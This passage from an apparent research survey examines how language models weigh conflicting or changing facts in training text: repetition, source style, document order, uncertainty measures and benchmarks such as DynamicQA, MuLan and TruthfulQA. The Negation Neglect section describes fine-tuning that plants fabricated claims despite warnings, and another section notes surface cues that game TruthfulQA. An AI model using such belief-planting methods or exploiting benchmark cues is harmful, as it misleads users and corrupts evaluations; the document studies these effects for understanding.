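All these ratios depend on how many times the model sees each statement, and duplicates change that number. Miao and Kearns tested the effect of deliberate repetition, first in simple word-pair models and then in transformers. In some of the word-pair models, adding an extra copy of about 6% of the training examples halved the rate of false statements but worsened calibration. When they repeated every example, calibration returned to its starting level, because doubling all the counts leaves every share unchanged.

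For the transformers, they wrote 10,000 fictional biographies with seven attributes each, including birth date, hometown and employer. They varied how often each biography appeared, so that the share of facts occurring only once ranged from 15.5% to 99.8% across training sets. They achieved the 40% cut in hallucination mentioned earlier by fine-tuning T5-small, a small Google model, normally for the first two thirds of training and then repeating 5% of the examples ten times. After the repetition, miscalibration stayed high and errors on direct questions about the biographies settled at about their earlier level, whereas without it those errors kept falling slowly.

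The researchers' explanation is that repetition moves probability toward statements the model is already confident about, and away from uncertain ones, where rare truths and plausible falsehoods are hard to tell apart. This makes the text the model freely generates more accurate, but its probabilities match how often each fact occurs less closely.

Every biography in the training text was true, so the study doesn't show what repetition does to a contested fact. If a model matches frequencies, extra copies of the documents naming town B would make it more likely to give B as Venning's birthplace, and so would removing duplicates of the documents naming town A. Repetition can therefore distort how a model represents disagreement, even when it reduces hallucination elsewhere.

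The effect of repetition also depended on when it happened and on the model's design. In T5-small and T5-large, repetition reduced false statements only when it came at the end of training. In GPT-2-medium and GPT-2-large, which have the same basic design as most current chat models, repetition at the start reduced false statements by 8 to 10%, and repetition at the end increased them. Miao and Kearns suggest that this difference comes from how the two designs process text, but they did not test this. Repeating examples at both the start and the end made little difference in any of the four models.

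## Why one version gains weight when the counts are equal

The experiments so far have tested a form of frequency matching that counts every document once. Suppose fifty newspaper articles place Orla Venning's birth in town A and fifty novels place it in town B. For a prompt that fits both kinds of text equally well, frequency matching predicts a 50/50 split. Several experiments have kept the counts equal while changing the style, source, wording or order of the documents, and the models often favored one version.

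The number of documents still matters. *Rewriting History* (2025) describes experiments that added or removed pretraining documents about a fact. Adding documents consistently promoted learning of the fact but did not guarantee it, and removing them suppressed learning but did not always prevent it.

### Newspapers against novels

In *Formality is Favored*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) invented 1,000 people and wrote two conflicting versions of each person's birth date, birthplace, university, field of study and employer. Five texts in one style, such as newspaper prose, gave the first version, and five in another style, such as that of a novel, gave the second. The researchers fine-tuned LLaMA-2-7B, a 2023 model from Meta, for five complete passes through all the texts.

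They then compared the model's probabilities for pairs of short, plain sentences, one for each version of a fact. Their *preference score* is the percentage of pairs in which the version from the first style had the higher probability. If style made no difference, the score would be near 50%.

| Styles compared | Average score | Birth dates only | Range over the other four attributes |
|---|---|---|---|
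| Newspaper over novel | 63.9% | 80.1% | 55.0–63.7% |
| Newspaper over social media | 60.7% | 77.6% | 52.5–61.3% |
| Scientific report over novel | 61.8% | 75.5% | 53.4–62.6% |
| Scientific report over social media | 59.1% | 76.0% | 54.3–55.8% |
| Newspaper over scientific report | 50.3% | 48.3% | 48.5–55.5% |
| Social media over novel | 50.2% | 52.9% | 45.8–54.7% |
| Good over poor spelling | 59.5% | 74.5% | 48.1–66.3% |

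The two formal styles tie, as do the two casual ones, and formal text beats casual text in all four comparisons between them. Birth dates account for much of formal text's lead. Without them, the newspaper's average against the novel falls to 59.9%. Dates may have this effect because a date could take 67,200 values in this dataset, while every other attribute had 100. That could make dates harder to learn and more sensitive to the text they appear in.

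The pattern also appeared in other models. Pythia-6.9B, from a family of openly released research models, ranked the newspaper version above the social media version in 77.3% of pairs, and larger Pythia models scored higher on this test. It ranked the version with good spelling higher in only 53.3% of pairs. Two models trained mainly for Chinese scored between 57 and 60% on translated versions of both tests. When Li and colleagues compared ten styles at once, textbooks, newspapers, scientific reports and Wikipedia-style text again ranked highest.

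The wording of the prompt had some effect on the scores, but it did not produce the newspaper version's overall lead. To check whether the plain test sentences favored that version by resembling newspaper prose, Li and colleagues rewrote them in the style of a novel. The newspaper version still won, with an average of 64.8%. The score for birth dates, however, fell from 80.1 to 57.0%, and the score for fields of study rose from 63.7 to 83.5%.

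Another experiment removed the conflict by training LLaMA-2-7B on one style at a time. The model learned facts faster from newspapers and scientific reports and reached higher accuracy on multiple-choice questions. Part of formal text's advantage may therefore be that it is easier to learn from, regardless of what the model has learned about its reliability.

Like pair accuracy, the preference score records only which version the model ranks first, not how much probability it gives the other, so the results are compatible with anything from a slight preference to majority collapse.

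### Agreement with other documents

Li and colleagues propose that models favour text with features that signal agreement with the rest of the training text. They suggest that newspaper reports match other documents more often than novels do, so models learn in pretraining to give more weight to facts in newspaper prose. They tested this with the names of invented newspapers, which had not appeared in pretraining.

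Each biography with a source now opened with "According to" and the name of a newspaper from group A or group B. The researchers divided the fictional people into two sets. For people in the evidence set, an A newspaper gave one version and a B newspaper gave another, and about ten more texts without a source supported one version or the other. For people in the test set, the training data contained only one text from an A newspaper and a contradictory one from a B newspaper.

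When the unsourced texts about the evidence set split 5:5, the preference score on the test set was close to 50%. As the split moved toward group A, the model increasingly ranked A's version higher for the test people too, even though the count for each of them was still one against one. With a 9:1 split, the preference grew during training and levelled off around the tenth epoch. The effect also appeared when every text cited the same fictional newspaper and the groups differed only in volume number, below 1,000 for A and above it for B, so the model had to learn a numerical boundary to tell the sources apart.

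This behaviour can be good prediction. In the 9:1 corpus, nine out of ten texts without a source agree with the A newspaper, and the test sentences had no source either. A predictor that applied this pattern to new people would therefore give A's version about 90% of the probability, even for someone with a single document on each side. Counting each person's documents separately misses the information in other people's biographies.

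The same method could undo the preference for newspapers. With no supporting texts, the fine-tuned model strongly favoured newspaper versions over novel versions. Balanced supporting texts brought the score to about 50%, and supporting texts that sided with the novels 9:1 reversed the preference. Agreement with other documents is therefore enough to create, remove or reverse a preference during fine-tuning. It may also have created the original preference during pretraining, but this is less certain. Li and colleagues did not test this because of the cost, and they caution that their synthetic results may not carry over to real data.

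### Weight set in training, and weight set by the prompt

There is evidence for two ways a model could favour one source. It could learn more from that source's documents during training, or it could learn every source's version and use the prompt to choose among them.

*Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2023) studied the first possibility with a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model. The researchers replaced the names of famous people with random strings that served as aliases. Some training lines defined an alias, for instance by linking "xyz" to Cleopatra. Each definition began with one of two meaningless tags. Separate documents contained questions and answers about the aliases, and these answers always matched the definitions with the first tag and never those with the second.

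In a second stage, the researchers trained the model on definitions of new aliases, without questions and answers to show which were right. The model then answered questions about these aliases better when their definitions had the first tag. The difference was small but consistent over 20 runs, and larger when the researchers asked directly whom an alias stood for. The training loss was essentially the same for both kinds of definition, so the model relied more on the first kind when answering even though it had learned to predict both about equally well.

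The model ignored the tag when it predicted correctness only half the time, but when the tag was right 95% of the time, the model relied on it more than on whether a particular definition fitted the answers. The effect became noticeable at about 1 billion parameters and grew with model size. On direct questions, definitions with a completely new tag did even better than those with the reliable tag, which remains unexplained.

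The researchers also trained probes, small classifiers that detect a property from a network's internal activations, to find out which tag had introduced an alias. The probes failed in the standard set-up, so the model was probably not looking up a definition's source when it answered. The source seems to have affected how much the model learned when it first processed the definition, although the cause is still unclear.

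The second possibility is the *persona hypothesis* of Joshi and colleagues. They propose that sources that tend to be truthful share recognisable features, so a model learns them as a group. The model then infers from the prompt which group the writer belongs to and continues the text as that group would. This is the source-mixture formula with the sources grouped by reliability. In the arithmetic experiment with reliable and unreliable authors, the small network computed both the true and the false result and used the author to select one. Probes could recover both results from its activations, whichever kind of author the prompt named. Their accuracy was 92 to 100% for true results and 79 to 96% for false ones, far above the scores for an unrelated operation.

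Joshi and colleagues also tested a full-sized model, the instruction-tuned chat model Alpaca, on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. A probe on the question alone could predict, moderately better than chance, whether the model's answer would be truthful. They then fine-tuned Alpaca on true answers to some of the questions and tested it on 164 others. According to an automatic judge, the share of truthful answers rose from 39% to 74%. Fine-tuning on false answers instead lowered it to 10%. Since the training and test questions covered unrelated facts, the researchers conclude that fine-tuning had changed which group of sources the model imitated.

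Part of the gain may come from learning to answer "no", which is often right on TruthfulQA because many of its questions rest on a false premise. On a separate set of misconceptions, truthfulness as judged by human raters rose only from 54 to 59%, well within the margin of error, while training on false answers still lowered it to 31%.

The persona hypothesis alone does not explain Li and colleagues' results, because prompts in the style of a novel should then have favoured the novels' version. The idea that models absorb more from reliable text does not explain why a few hundred unrelated questions could make Alpaca so much more or less truthful. Both mechanisms can operate in the same model, and under either one, which version counts as the majority depends on how much weight each text gets as well as on the number of texts.

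If each document i has a weight wᵢ, the predicted share of answer A is the total weight of the A documents divided by the total weight of all documents. Suppose Venning's seventy A documents are forum posts with a weight of 1, and the thirty B documents are newspaper articles with a weight of 3. The totals are 70 and 90, so the model gives the two towns nearly even odds, with B at 56%. Greedy decoding then produces B, even though fewer documents support it, and someone who knew only the raw count might conclude that the model did not represent the disagreement in its sources. With fifty documents on each side, the same weights produce a 75/25 split in favor of B, which looks like sharpening.

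These weights are illustrative, and preference scores are not enough to calculate real ones. An experimenter could estimate them by swapping the styles, so that the newspapers name A and the forum posts name B. If the split reverses, style caused it. Quantity can also outweigh source. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) found that repeating a less credible source's claim could reverse a model's preference for the more credible one, although it studied contradictions within a prompt, which is a different setting from training.

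### Text that mentions a version only to deny it

A fact-checking page may repeat the story that Venning came from town B and then explain that it is false. Such a page does not assert B, so it should add nothing to B's share. In 2026, Mayne, McKinney and colleagues tested what models learn from such text and named the resulting effect *Negation Neglect*.

The researchers made up six claims, including that the singer Ed Sheeran won the 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics. For each claim, they generated varied documents that presented it as true, then added several sentences before and after each document warning that the content was fabricated. They fine-tuned a separate copy of Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, a large model from Alibaba, on each claim's documents. They then asked fifty questions of four types about each claim to measure the belief rate, which is how often the model answered as if the claim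 were true.

Fine-tuning on the documents with warnings raised the average belief rate from 2.5% to 88.6%. Training on the same documents without the warnings gave 92.4%, so the warnings made almost no difference. Repeating them around every sentence that mentioned the claim did not help much either. When the researchers put the documents and their warnings in the prompt instead, the belief rate was only 15.3%, so the model could interpret the warnings. A smaller Qwen model reached belief rates above 97% even when its training documents described the claims as fiction or as having a 3% chance of being true.

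Two changes to the text did help. Adding the true version of events, such as the name of the real winner, reduced the belief rate to 39.9%. Putting the denial into the claim itself, as in "Ed Sheeran did not win", reduced it to 0% for one of the two claims tested and 7% for the other. The claim with the 7% rate was about an invented man whom the documents described as not being a dentist. In open-ended answers the model denied that he was one, but it still tended to write "dentist" when filling in a blank, because the repeated denials had linked his name to the profession.

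Krasheninnikov and colleagues found a weaker effect of local negation in a side experiment that used "is" and "is not" in place of their random tags. The model learned the "is" statements better when asked directly about a person's identity, but not when asked about attributes such as the country where the person had lived.

The training loss does not explain why the warnings failed, because a model can fit the documents equally well while treating the claim as false. Mayne and colleagues showed this by adding 150 questions to the training data, with answers that denied the claim. The resulting model treated the claim as false, and its loss on unseen documents with warnings was 1.12, the same as for a model trained without the questions. When the researchers removed the questions and continued training on the documents, the model quickly returned to treating the claim as true. They attribute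 this to a bias toward representing claims as true, but do not know where the bias comes from.

Their result also bears on weighting by source. If pretraining had taught models a general way to discount unreliable text, an explicit warning should have triggered it. Mayne and colleagues infer that any such mechanism is either narrow or weaker than one might expect. Krasheninnikov and colleagues' tags did lead models to discount unreliable text, but they had repeatedly predicted answers in other documents, whereas the warnings in the Negation Neglect documents predicted nothing outside those documents.

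A debunking page may therefore add weight to the answer it debunks, especially if it repeats the claim in full and puts the denial in a separate sentence. A corpus that asserts only A could then produce a model that gives B noticeable probability. How often this happens in ordinary pretraining is unknown. The experiments fine-tuned models on many documents about a single claim, whereas any one falsehood is rare in web text, which usually contains the true version too. One of the researchers also recalled an unpublished run in which half the documents supported a claim and half denied it in the same sentence that stated it. For the most implausible claims, the belief rate ended near zero. The recollection is informal, but it suggests that well-phrased denials can outweigh an equal number of assertions.

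### The order of the documents

*Specialists Learn Faster* (Zhao and Zhu, 2026) tested the effect of document order with yearly records of 25,000 fictional people from 2000 to 2024. Birthplaces stayed the same, while employers changed often. Zhao and Zhu trained GPT-2-style models from scratch on the same records, either with each person's records in chronological order or with all records shuffled.

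A 110-million-parameter model trained on records in chronological order answered well about the years it had just been trained on and poorly about earlier ones, and this pattern repeated in each of five epochs. A model trained on the records in shuffled order did well on every period. Each record began with its year, so the records did not contradict each other, but the chronological model made little use of the year.

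Zhao and Zhu explain this by calculating how much the year can lower the loss. Let I be the person and attribute, Y the year and V the answer. The difference between the lowest loss a predictor can reach without the year and the lowest it can reach with it is

R = MI(V; Y | I),

the mutual information between answer and year once the person and attribute are known. Over a short stretch of chronological training, a person's employer rarely changes, so the year adds almost nothing and R is close to zero. Each batch then pushes the model toward the current employer without teaching it to connect employers with years. Shuffling places different employers close together in training, and the model needs the year to tell them apart.

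Training order also affected how quickly a new answer displaced an old one. In 110-million-parameter models trained on records without years, a new value overtook the old one after 51 update steps if the training had been chronological and after 88 if it had been shuffled.

*Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026) reports similar evidence from fine-tuning runs that contained two groups of planted, artificial strings. Moving the second group from after the first to before it strengthened memorisation of 86% of the first group's strings, although the first group's positions and the number of appearances stayed the same. The strings did not contradict one another, so the result concerns interference between texts in general.

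If the thirty documents naming town B came last, they could have more influence than their number suggests, without necessarily erasing A. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) found that after twenty later rounds of training on other facts, the facts a model answered wrongly could still be detected in its log-probabilities. A model may even retain information about the order in which it learned facts. Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025), in *Fresh in memory*, fine-tuned a small Llama model on six sets of facts in turn, and probes could distinguish names in the first set from names in the last with over 90% accuracy. After 30 more epochs on all six sets mixed together, accuracy was still about 63%, against 50% for guessing. They left the study of contradictory statements from different stages for future work.

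Such strong ordering is unlikely in a well-shuffled corpus, where newer facts aren't concentrated near the end and pages stating the older version may have accumulated for years. *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (2026) found cases in four open-weight models where including a date in the prompt could elicit the newer fact, but the model was otherwise more likely to give the outdated one.

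## Output probabilities on real disputed and changing facts

In the training experiments, researchers wrote the text or planted the errors, so they could control or record how often each version appeared. People outside the company that developed a commercial model usually can't count the versions of a real fact in its training text. Researchers have instead looked for evidence outside the training text that a fact has rival versions, then measured how widely a trained model spreads its answers.

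### Edit histories as a stand-in for disagreement

Marjanović and colleagues based their dataset, DynamicQA, on the edit histories of Wikipedia and of Wikidata, its companion database of structured facts. The dataset has 2,500 static questions about facts with no recorded Wikidata edits and 2,495 temporal questions about facts with 2 to 23 recorded edits. Both sets come from an existing collection of 14,000 trivia questions that follow fixed templates, such as asking who produced a given film.

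Another 694 questions are disputable and come from articles that Wikipedia lists as controversial. The researchers looked for places where one editor replaced a word and the next edit restored the old text, and treated the two words as rival answers. They dropped cases with anonymous editors, to exclude vandalism, and cases where the words were near-synonyms. A language model then wrote a question for each remaining pair, and human annotators checked the results. The annotators' agreement was only moderate, at 0.44 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance.

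These edit counts only loosely measure disagreement in the training text. A Wikidata edit may correct a mistake or swap one synonym for another, and some of the questions, such as who directed a film, have answers that do not change. In *Temporal Conflicts in LLMs*, Dey, Ounis and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiments and found that 1,369 of the 2,495 temporal facts had an edit count of 2, only one more than the static facts. Two editors may also fight over one word in an article while the rest of the web agrees. Neither count gives the share of documents behind each answer, so DynamicQA cannot test frequency matching, only whether models spread their answers more widely on facts that probably have rival versions.

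### The entropy results

Marjanović and colleagues tested three chat models with about 7 billion parameters each: Llama-2, Mistral and Qwen2. For every question, they sampled ten answers and used another model to group answers with the same meaning. From the groups' probabilities they computed *semantic entropy*, a measure of spread meant to ignore differences in wording. They expected semantic entropy to be higher for temporal and disputable facts. The table gives the average scores when the models saw only the question, alongside the scores from Dey and colleagues' rerun.

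| Model | Run | Static | Temporal | Disputable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | Original | 17.71 | 17.35 | 18.97 |
| Llama-2 | Rerun | 15.16 | 17.31 | 17.94 |
| Mistral | Original | 11.49 | 11.74 | 12.42 |
| Mistral | Rerun | 11.15 | 11.32 | 11.96 |
| Qwen2 | Original | 10.43 | 11.09 | 10.40 |
| Qwen2 | Rerun | 10.39 | 11.04 | 10.31 |

DynamicQA claims in its abstract that models show more intra-memory conflict on dynamic facts, which include both temporal and disputable facts, than on static ones. The original scores support this in four of six comparisons. Disputable facts score higher than static ones in Llama-2 and Mistral but not in Qwen2, and temporal facts score higher than static ones in Mistral and Qwen2 but lower in Llama-2.

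In the rerun, dynamic facts score higher in five of six comparisons, although Dey and colleagues report no such trend. The change from the original results comes entirely from Llama-2's static score, which fell by 2.5 points, about twice the largest original gap between static and dynamic facts. The rerun used the same models and released code, and averages over 2,500 questions should vary much less than this by chance. The cause is unknown, but a measure that changes this much between runs is weak evidence for differences of half a point.

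### What the score measures

Ten samples can form at most ten groups, so if the groups' probabilities are rescaled to add up to one, their entropy cannot exceed ln 10, about 2.30 nats. But the reported averages are between 10 and 19. An entropy of 17.7 nats would correspond to an even spread over about 49 million answers, which is implausible for a question about who produced *Titanic*.

The formula explains these values. With V groups of answers g₁, …, g_V, the score is

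SE = −(ln p(g₁) + … + ln p(g_V)) / V,

where p(g) is the sum of the probabilities the model gave to the sampled answers in group g. Nothing makes these probabilities add up to one. The score is therefore an average negative log probability, and it depends on how improbable the exact strings are as well as on how many meanings compete.

Long answers raise the score. The prompt asked for a single word, but the models could write up to 20 tokens. A 20-token answer in which each token has a probability of 41% scores almost 18, close to Llama-2's average, even if all ten samples have the same meaning and nearly the same wording. Rare names also raise the score, because they often take several tokens that are hard to predict. Marjanović and colleagues conclude from Llama-2's high scores that it has the most intra-memory conflict of the three models, but it may have written longer answers.

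The formula also gives every group the same weight, however probable it is. Suppose one model splits 50/50 between towns A and B as the birthplace of Orla Venning, and another splits 95/5. Their true entropies are 0.69 and 0.20 nats. If both towns appear among the samples, and each group counts its one-word answer once, the 50/50 split scores 0.69 and the 95/5 split scores 1.52. The second model is wrongly scored as more uncertain because the improbable answer gets half the weight in the average.

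Sampling can hide disagreement too. Dey and colleagues report that the released code draws its samples at temperature 0.5. At that setting, ten samples usually don't include the minority answer in an 85/15 split, so the calculation leaves it out.

Static and temporal questions use the same templates, so the comparison between them is fairly even. The disputable questions come from a different source and may require longer or rarer answers. This makes the largest gap in the original results, Llama-2's 1.3-point difference between disputable and static facts, one of the hardest to interpret.

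The models also answered few questions correctly without a supporting passage. The original paper reported 7 to 13% accuracy on static and temporal questions. Dey and colleagues traced part of this low score to a coding error, which also compared each answer with a false substitute and then halved the total. The corrected figures are 17 to 23% for static facts and 12 to 18% for temporal ones, under a lenient test that accepts partial word overlap. The models still got more than three quarters of the questions wrong, so much of the spread may come from missing knowledge rather than disagreement.

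Marjanović and colleagues also took a measurement that comes closer to the probability of a minority answer. They forced each model to produce a substitute answer and recorded the average loss per token. For disputable facts, the substitute was one of the two words from the edit war, while for static facts it was the name of a similar entity. The loss was significantly higher on disputable facts. If the models had learned both disputed versions well, one would expect it to be lower, since a version from the training text should be easier to produce than an arbitrary similar name. However, the two groups call for different kinds of words, which may account for the difference. The paper does not compare the losses of the two disputed versions, so it does not show how the models split probability between them.

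### Resistance to new information

DynamicQA also gave the models a Wikipedia passage with each question. For static and temporal facts, the passage was genuine in half of the trials and contained the substitute answer in the other half. For disputable facts, each passage supported one of the two rival versions. A model counted as "persuaded" if it switched to the passage's answer.

| Model | Static | Temporal | Disputable |
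|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 78.4% | 61.0% | 63.8% |
| Mistral | 70.5% | 51.6% | 62.5% |
| Qwen2 | 61.5% | 44.8% | 59.5% |

All three models switched most often on static facts and least often on temporal ones. Dey and colleagues also found static facts the easiest to change, both in the same three models and in three sizes of Google's Gemma 3.

Marjanović and colleagues had predicted this resistance because they expected competing answers to make a model harder to update, but simple probability suggests the opposite. It takes much less evidence from a passage to make town B the model's top answer if the model already gives B a probability of 30% than if it gives B 1%. If the temporal facts really had widely spread answers, passages should have changed them more easily. Their resistance may therefore have some other cause.

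The entropy scores are inconclusive because they hardly predict how a passage affects a model. A *coherent persuasion score* measured this effect by comparing the model's output distributions with and without the passage. On Llama-2's temporal questions, the correlation between this score and semantic entropy was 0.003. The score's correlation with the number of edits was −0.27, so facts with more edits were somewhat harder to shift. In a regression that also included the popularity of each subject and answer, entropy before the passage was added had no detectable effect in Llama-2 and small effects in opposite directions in Mistral and Qwen2.

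The paper itself concludes that semantic entropy picks up other influences besides intra-memory conflict. Isabelle Augenstein, one of its researchers, discussed the project again in a 2025 lecture, *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*. She reported the resistance of dynamic facts as the main finding and called for new measures of intra-memory conflict, but did not repeat the claim that these facts have higher entropy.

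### Confidence on facts that change

*MuLan* (Fierro, Garneau and colleagues, 2024) identified changing facts by the type of relation instead of by edits. Some of its Wikidata relations have an answer that changes over time, such as the team a footballer plays for, while others have one lasting answer. A third group, used as a control, has several lasting answers at once, such as the countries that border France. A model may see many teams for one footballer and many neighbours for one country, but only the teams replace each other over time. In both cases the model's probability can be split among the answers, because cross-entropy training on one answer to a prompt lowers the probability of the others, even if they are also correct. *Estimating LLM Uncertainty with Evidence* (2025) derives this from the gradients of the loss.

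The researchers tested three base models and their instruction-tuned versions on about 47,000 questions. They defined confidence as the probability of the first token in the greedy answer. The table gives this confidence for the base models, with a word-overlap accuracy score out of 100 in brackets.

| Base model | One lasting answer | Several lasting answers | Changing answer |
|---|---|---|---|
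| LLaMA | 0.41 (55) | 0.36 (49) | 0.27 (25) |
| Llama-2 | 0.55 (59) | 0.41 (51) | 0.28 (27) |
| Falcon | 0.37 (51) | 0.26 (45) | 0.19 (17) |

Confidence fell, as expected, when a question had several lasting answers, and fell further when the answer changed over time. The instruction-tuned models showed the same order. This pattern is more consistent than DynamicQA's entropy scores, and it appears in base models, where the arithmetic of frequency matching applies most directly.

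Lower confidence on the changing facts does not establish that the models represent rival versions. Accuracy was lower than in the control group by about half or more, while confidence was lower by only a quarter to a third. The models had learned less about the changing facts, which could lower their confidence even without disagreement in the text. The first token is also a crude measure of confidence, since a model can spread probability across several ways to begin a sentence while strongly favouring one answer.

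A linear probe on the models' activations distinguished changing from lasting facts with 74 to 89% accuracy, depending on the model and the comparison. A simple classifier given only the words of the question templates reached 60 to 64%. The models therefore carry some information about which kinds of fact change. But distinguishing types of question does not show that a model has stored two teams for a particular footballer.

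Dey and colleagues confirmed that confidence is lower on MuLan's changing facts, including in Gemma 3. When they applied the same measure to DynamicQA, all four models they tested were slightly *more* confident on temporal facts than on static ones, by 0.01 to 0.04. So the result depends on how researchers choose the changing facts. MuLan's relations are a better guide to which facts change than a count of two edits, but its changing and static facts also differ in topic and difficulty.

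The two studies also had different results on updating. Fierro and colleagues told models to imagine that a fact had changed, then asked about that fact. Llama-2 adopted the new answer for 72.5% of changing facts and 56.6% of facts with one lasting answer. Most of the other models also updated changing facts more readily, but the original LLaMA updated them less readily. The experiment used only facts that a model had answered correctly and with high confidence, which excluded most cases where ignorance might affect the results.

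To find the source of the contradiction, Dey and colleagues tried each method on the other dataset. MuLan's changing facts were easier to update under both methods. Under MuLan's method, DynamicQA's temporal facts were harder to update in three of four models and about equally easy in the fourth. On MuLan's test, the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 updated changing facts more easily, while the 1- and 12-billion-parameter versions updated changing and unchanging facts almost equally often. Ease of updating is a poor sign of disagreement in the training text because it varies with the dataset and the model.

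### Counting answers in open corpora

A better test would count how many training documents assert each version of a fact, then compare each version's share with the probability the model gives it. This is possible for OLMo 2, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, because the institute publishes the training text. *OLMoTrace* (2025) describes a tool that searches all 4.6 trillion tokens used to train one of these models. No published study appears to have made this comparison for rival answers to the same question, but several have come close.

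*Generalization v.s. Memorization* (2024) compares the frequency of word sequences in the training text with the probabilities Pythia models assign. It calls the agreement between them *distributional memorization*, which was associated with better factual question answering. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (2025) defines this measure as a rank correlation over the tokens of a target text. A rank correlation depends only on the order of the values, and that order is the same if the training text splits 70/30 between two answers and the model splits 99/1. The measure therefore cannot distinguish frequency matching from sharpening or majority collapse. It also covers the tokens of a single target text and does not compare competing answers.

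Other studies count the people, places and concepts that a question mentions. *LUMOS* (Ye, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared OLMo 2's answers on material from its training text with its answers about later events. The largest model, with 32 billion parameters, answered 80 to 83% of multiple-choice questions correctly on the training material and about 44% on the later events. The questions about later events were mainly ones that the models had repeatedly failed in open-ended form, so the 44% is lower than it would be on a representative set. The model still gave its most frequent answer to these questions in nearly 80% of repeated samples, which shows that a model can answer consistently without any document that supports the answer. *Supposedly Equivalent Facts That Aren't?* (2025) also relates entity counts to OLMo 2's answers, but it uses greedy decoding, which hides any split between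 answers.

The closest case to a changing fact comes from medicine. *Facts Fade Fast* (2025) tested whether models give outdated conclusions from systematic reviews, which summarise the evidence on a treatment. Older reviews appear more often than newer ones in OLMo's training text, and the paper hypothesises that this could strengthen outdated answers. The outdated conclusion may well be the majority answer in that text, but the paper counted how often the reviews appear, not how many documents state each conclusion.

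*The One-Word Census* (2026) compared the one-word answers of 105 models in 96 categories, such as a vegetable or a desert. The answers departed strongly from word frequency, though the questions had no single right answer. On average, the most common answer made up 63% of the answers in a category. It would have made up 12% if models had picked among the same answers in proportion to general word frequency. The most common answer was also the most frequent word in only 14 categories. For example, "potato" is a more common word than "carrot", but only 4 of 828 answers for a vegetable were "potato".

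These figures don't establish extreme sharpening, because word counts are the wrong baseline. A model that matched frequencies would reproduce how often each word follows a request to name a vegetable, and a word can be common in recipes without being a common answer to that request. The census also pools many models, so its figures reflect how much the models agree with each other as well as how narrowly each one answers.

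Even when training text is public, it is difficult to measure how often something appears in it. *Dreaming Up Authors* (2026) tried to measure the prevalence of academic papers by searching for their titles and first authors. Changing the query's format reduced the counts for most papers almost to zero, and the paper concludes that such counts do not reliably measure prevalence. *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded* (2026) adds that an exact search misses copies with different punctuation or line breaks, and that the public index the paper used for OLMo 2 omits the last stage of pretraining.

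An exact search for "Orla Venning was born in" would miss most other ways of stating her disputed birthplace. A search for her name and a town would return too much, including pages that say she visited the town or deny she was born there. A usable study would have to classify what each document asserts, add up the model's probabilities over all the wordings of each answer, and use the base model.

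### Common misconceptions

Common misconceptions, the usual example of false majority answers, aren't necessarily the majority answer in text. Many people may believe a myth without writing about it, and most articles that discuss it may have been written to refute it.

*Humans are more gullible than LLMs in believing common psychological myths* (2025) reports that models endorse such myths, including the idea that people are either left-brained or right-brained, less than people do. According to the paper, training text is likely to contain both promotion and refutation of these myths. Models may give more weight to reliable sources, or refutations may outnumber endorsements in the training text. Without counts of refutations and endorsements, we can't tell which explanation is right.

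Larger models of the GPT-3 generation did worse on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite misconceptions, which seemed to show that better text prediction produces more false answers. *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA*, a January 2025 post by the benchmark's developers, attributes this to the larger models' improved ability to reproduce errors in their training text. It also reports that the trend has reversed, with larger recent models scoring higher even without post-training, so greater size does not inevitably make a model more likely to repeat popular errors. In the same results, base models still score well below chat models of similar general ability.

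The scores are weaker evidence of how models handle misconceptions than they seem, because some versions of the test contain cues to the right answers. *Gaming TruthfulQA* (TurnTrout, 2025) showed that simple rules could score 79.6% on the original multiple-choice version without using the questions. The developers responded with a version that pairs each true answer with one false answer of similar form and length. *Judging by the Cover* (2026) found that the revised test still contains cues. Without the question, a basic classifier that uses six surface features, including the number of negations and the length of the answer, picks the true answer 68.9% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. In September 2026, *Judging by the Cover* found that this was higher than the scores of 16 of the 18 models on one public leaderboard, although it cautions that the two figures measure different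 things.

Even a clean version of the test would measure only pair accuracy, not how much probability the model still gives the misconception. Nobody has counted how often the training text asserts each answer, so a correct choice could mean that most of the text gives that answer, that the model gives more weight to reliable text, or that it has a method for working out the truth.

The answer may also depend on when training stops. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) follows models through pretraining and tests whether they track what is true or what merely sounds true. The prompts contain examples that are obviously true or obviously false, such as the false claim that the Renaissance began in Japan. The test claims are surprising truths and common misconceptions, so plausibility is a poor guide to the right answer. The models switched back and forth between tracking truth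 and tracking plausibility as training continued, rather than improving steadily, so a single test of a finished model may show either pattern.

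## Telling disagreement apart from ignorance

Suppose a base model gives towns A and B a probability of 50% each as the birthplace of Orla Venning, the fictional botanist, and does the same for Ivo Marrable, another fictional person. Of the hundred documents about Venning, half name town A and half name town B, so the model's probabilities match its training text. Only three documents mention Marrable's birthplace, and all three name town A. The model still gives each town 50% because it never learned where he was born.

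A larger model or a quick search would probably settle Marrable's birthplace, but a search for Venning's would return the same contradictory pages, and the user would have to judge between them. Semantic entropy has the same value in both cases, which is one reason the DynamicQA scores were hard to interpret.

### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

Statisticians call uncertainty *epistemic* if it comes from a gap in the model's knowledge that more data or a better model could close. They call it *aleatoric* if it comes from variation in the data themselves, which further training cannot remove. Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, express the distinction as an equation. If p\* is the true distribution of answers and p is the model's, then

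CE(p\*, p) = H(p\*) + KL(p\* ‖ p).

The left side is the cross-entropy, the model's average log loss when answers follow p\*. The entropy H(p\*) is the aleatoric part. The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(p\* ‖ p) is the epistemic part, the extra loss from predicting p instead of p\*. If the model answers 50/50, the total is the same for both botanists, but the parts differ.

| Question | What p\* describes | p\*, A/B | Total (nats) | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
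|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marrable | The documents | 100/0 | 0.693 | 0 | 0.693 |
| Venning | The documents | 50/50 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| Venning | The actual birthplace | 100/0 | 0.693 | 0 | 0.693 |

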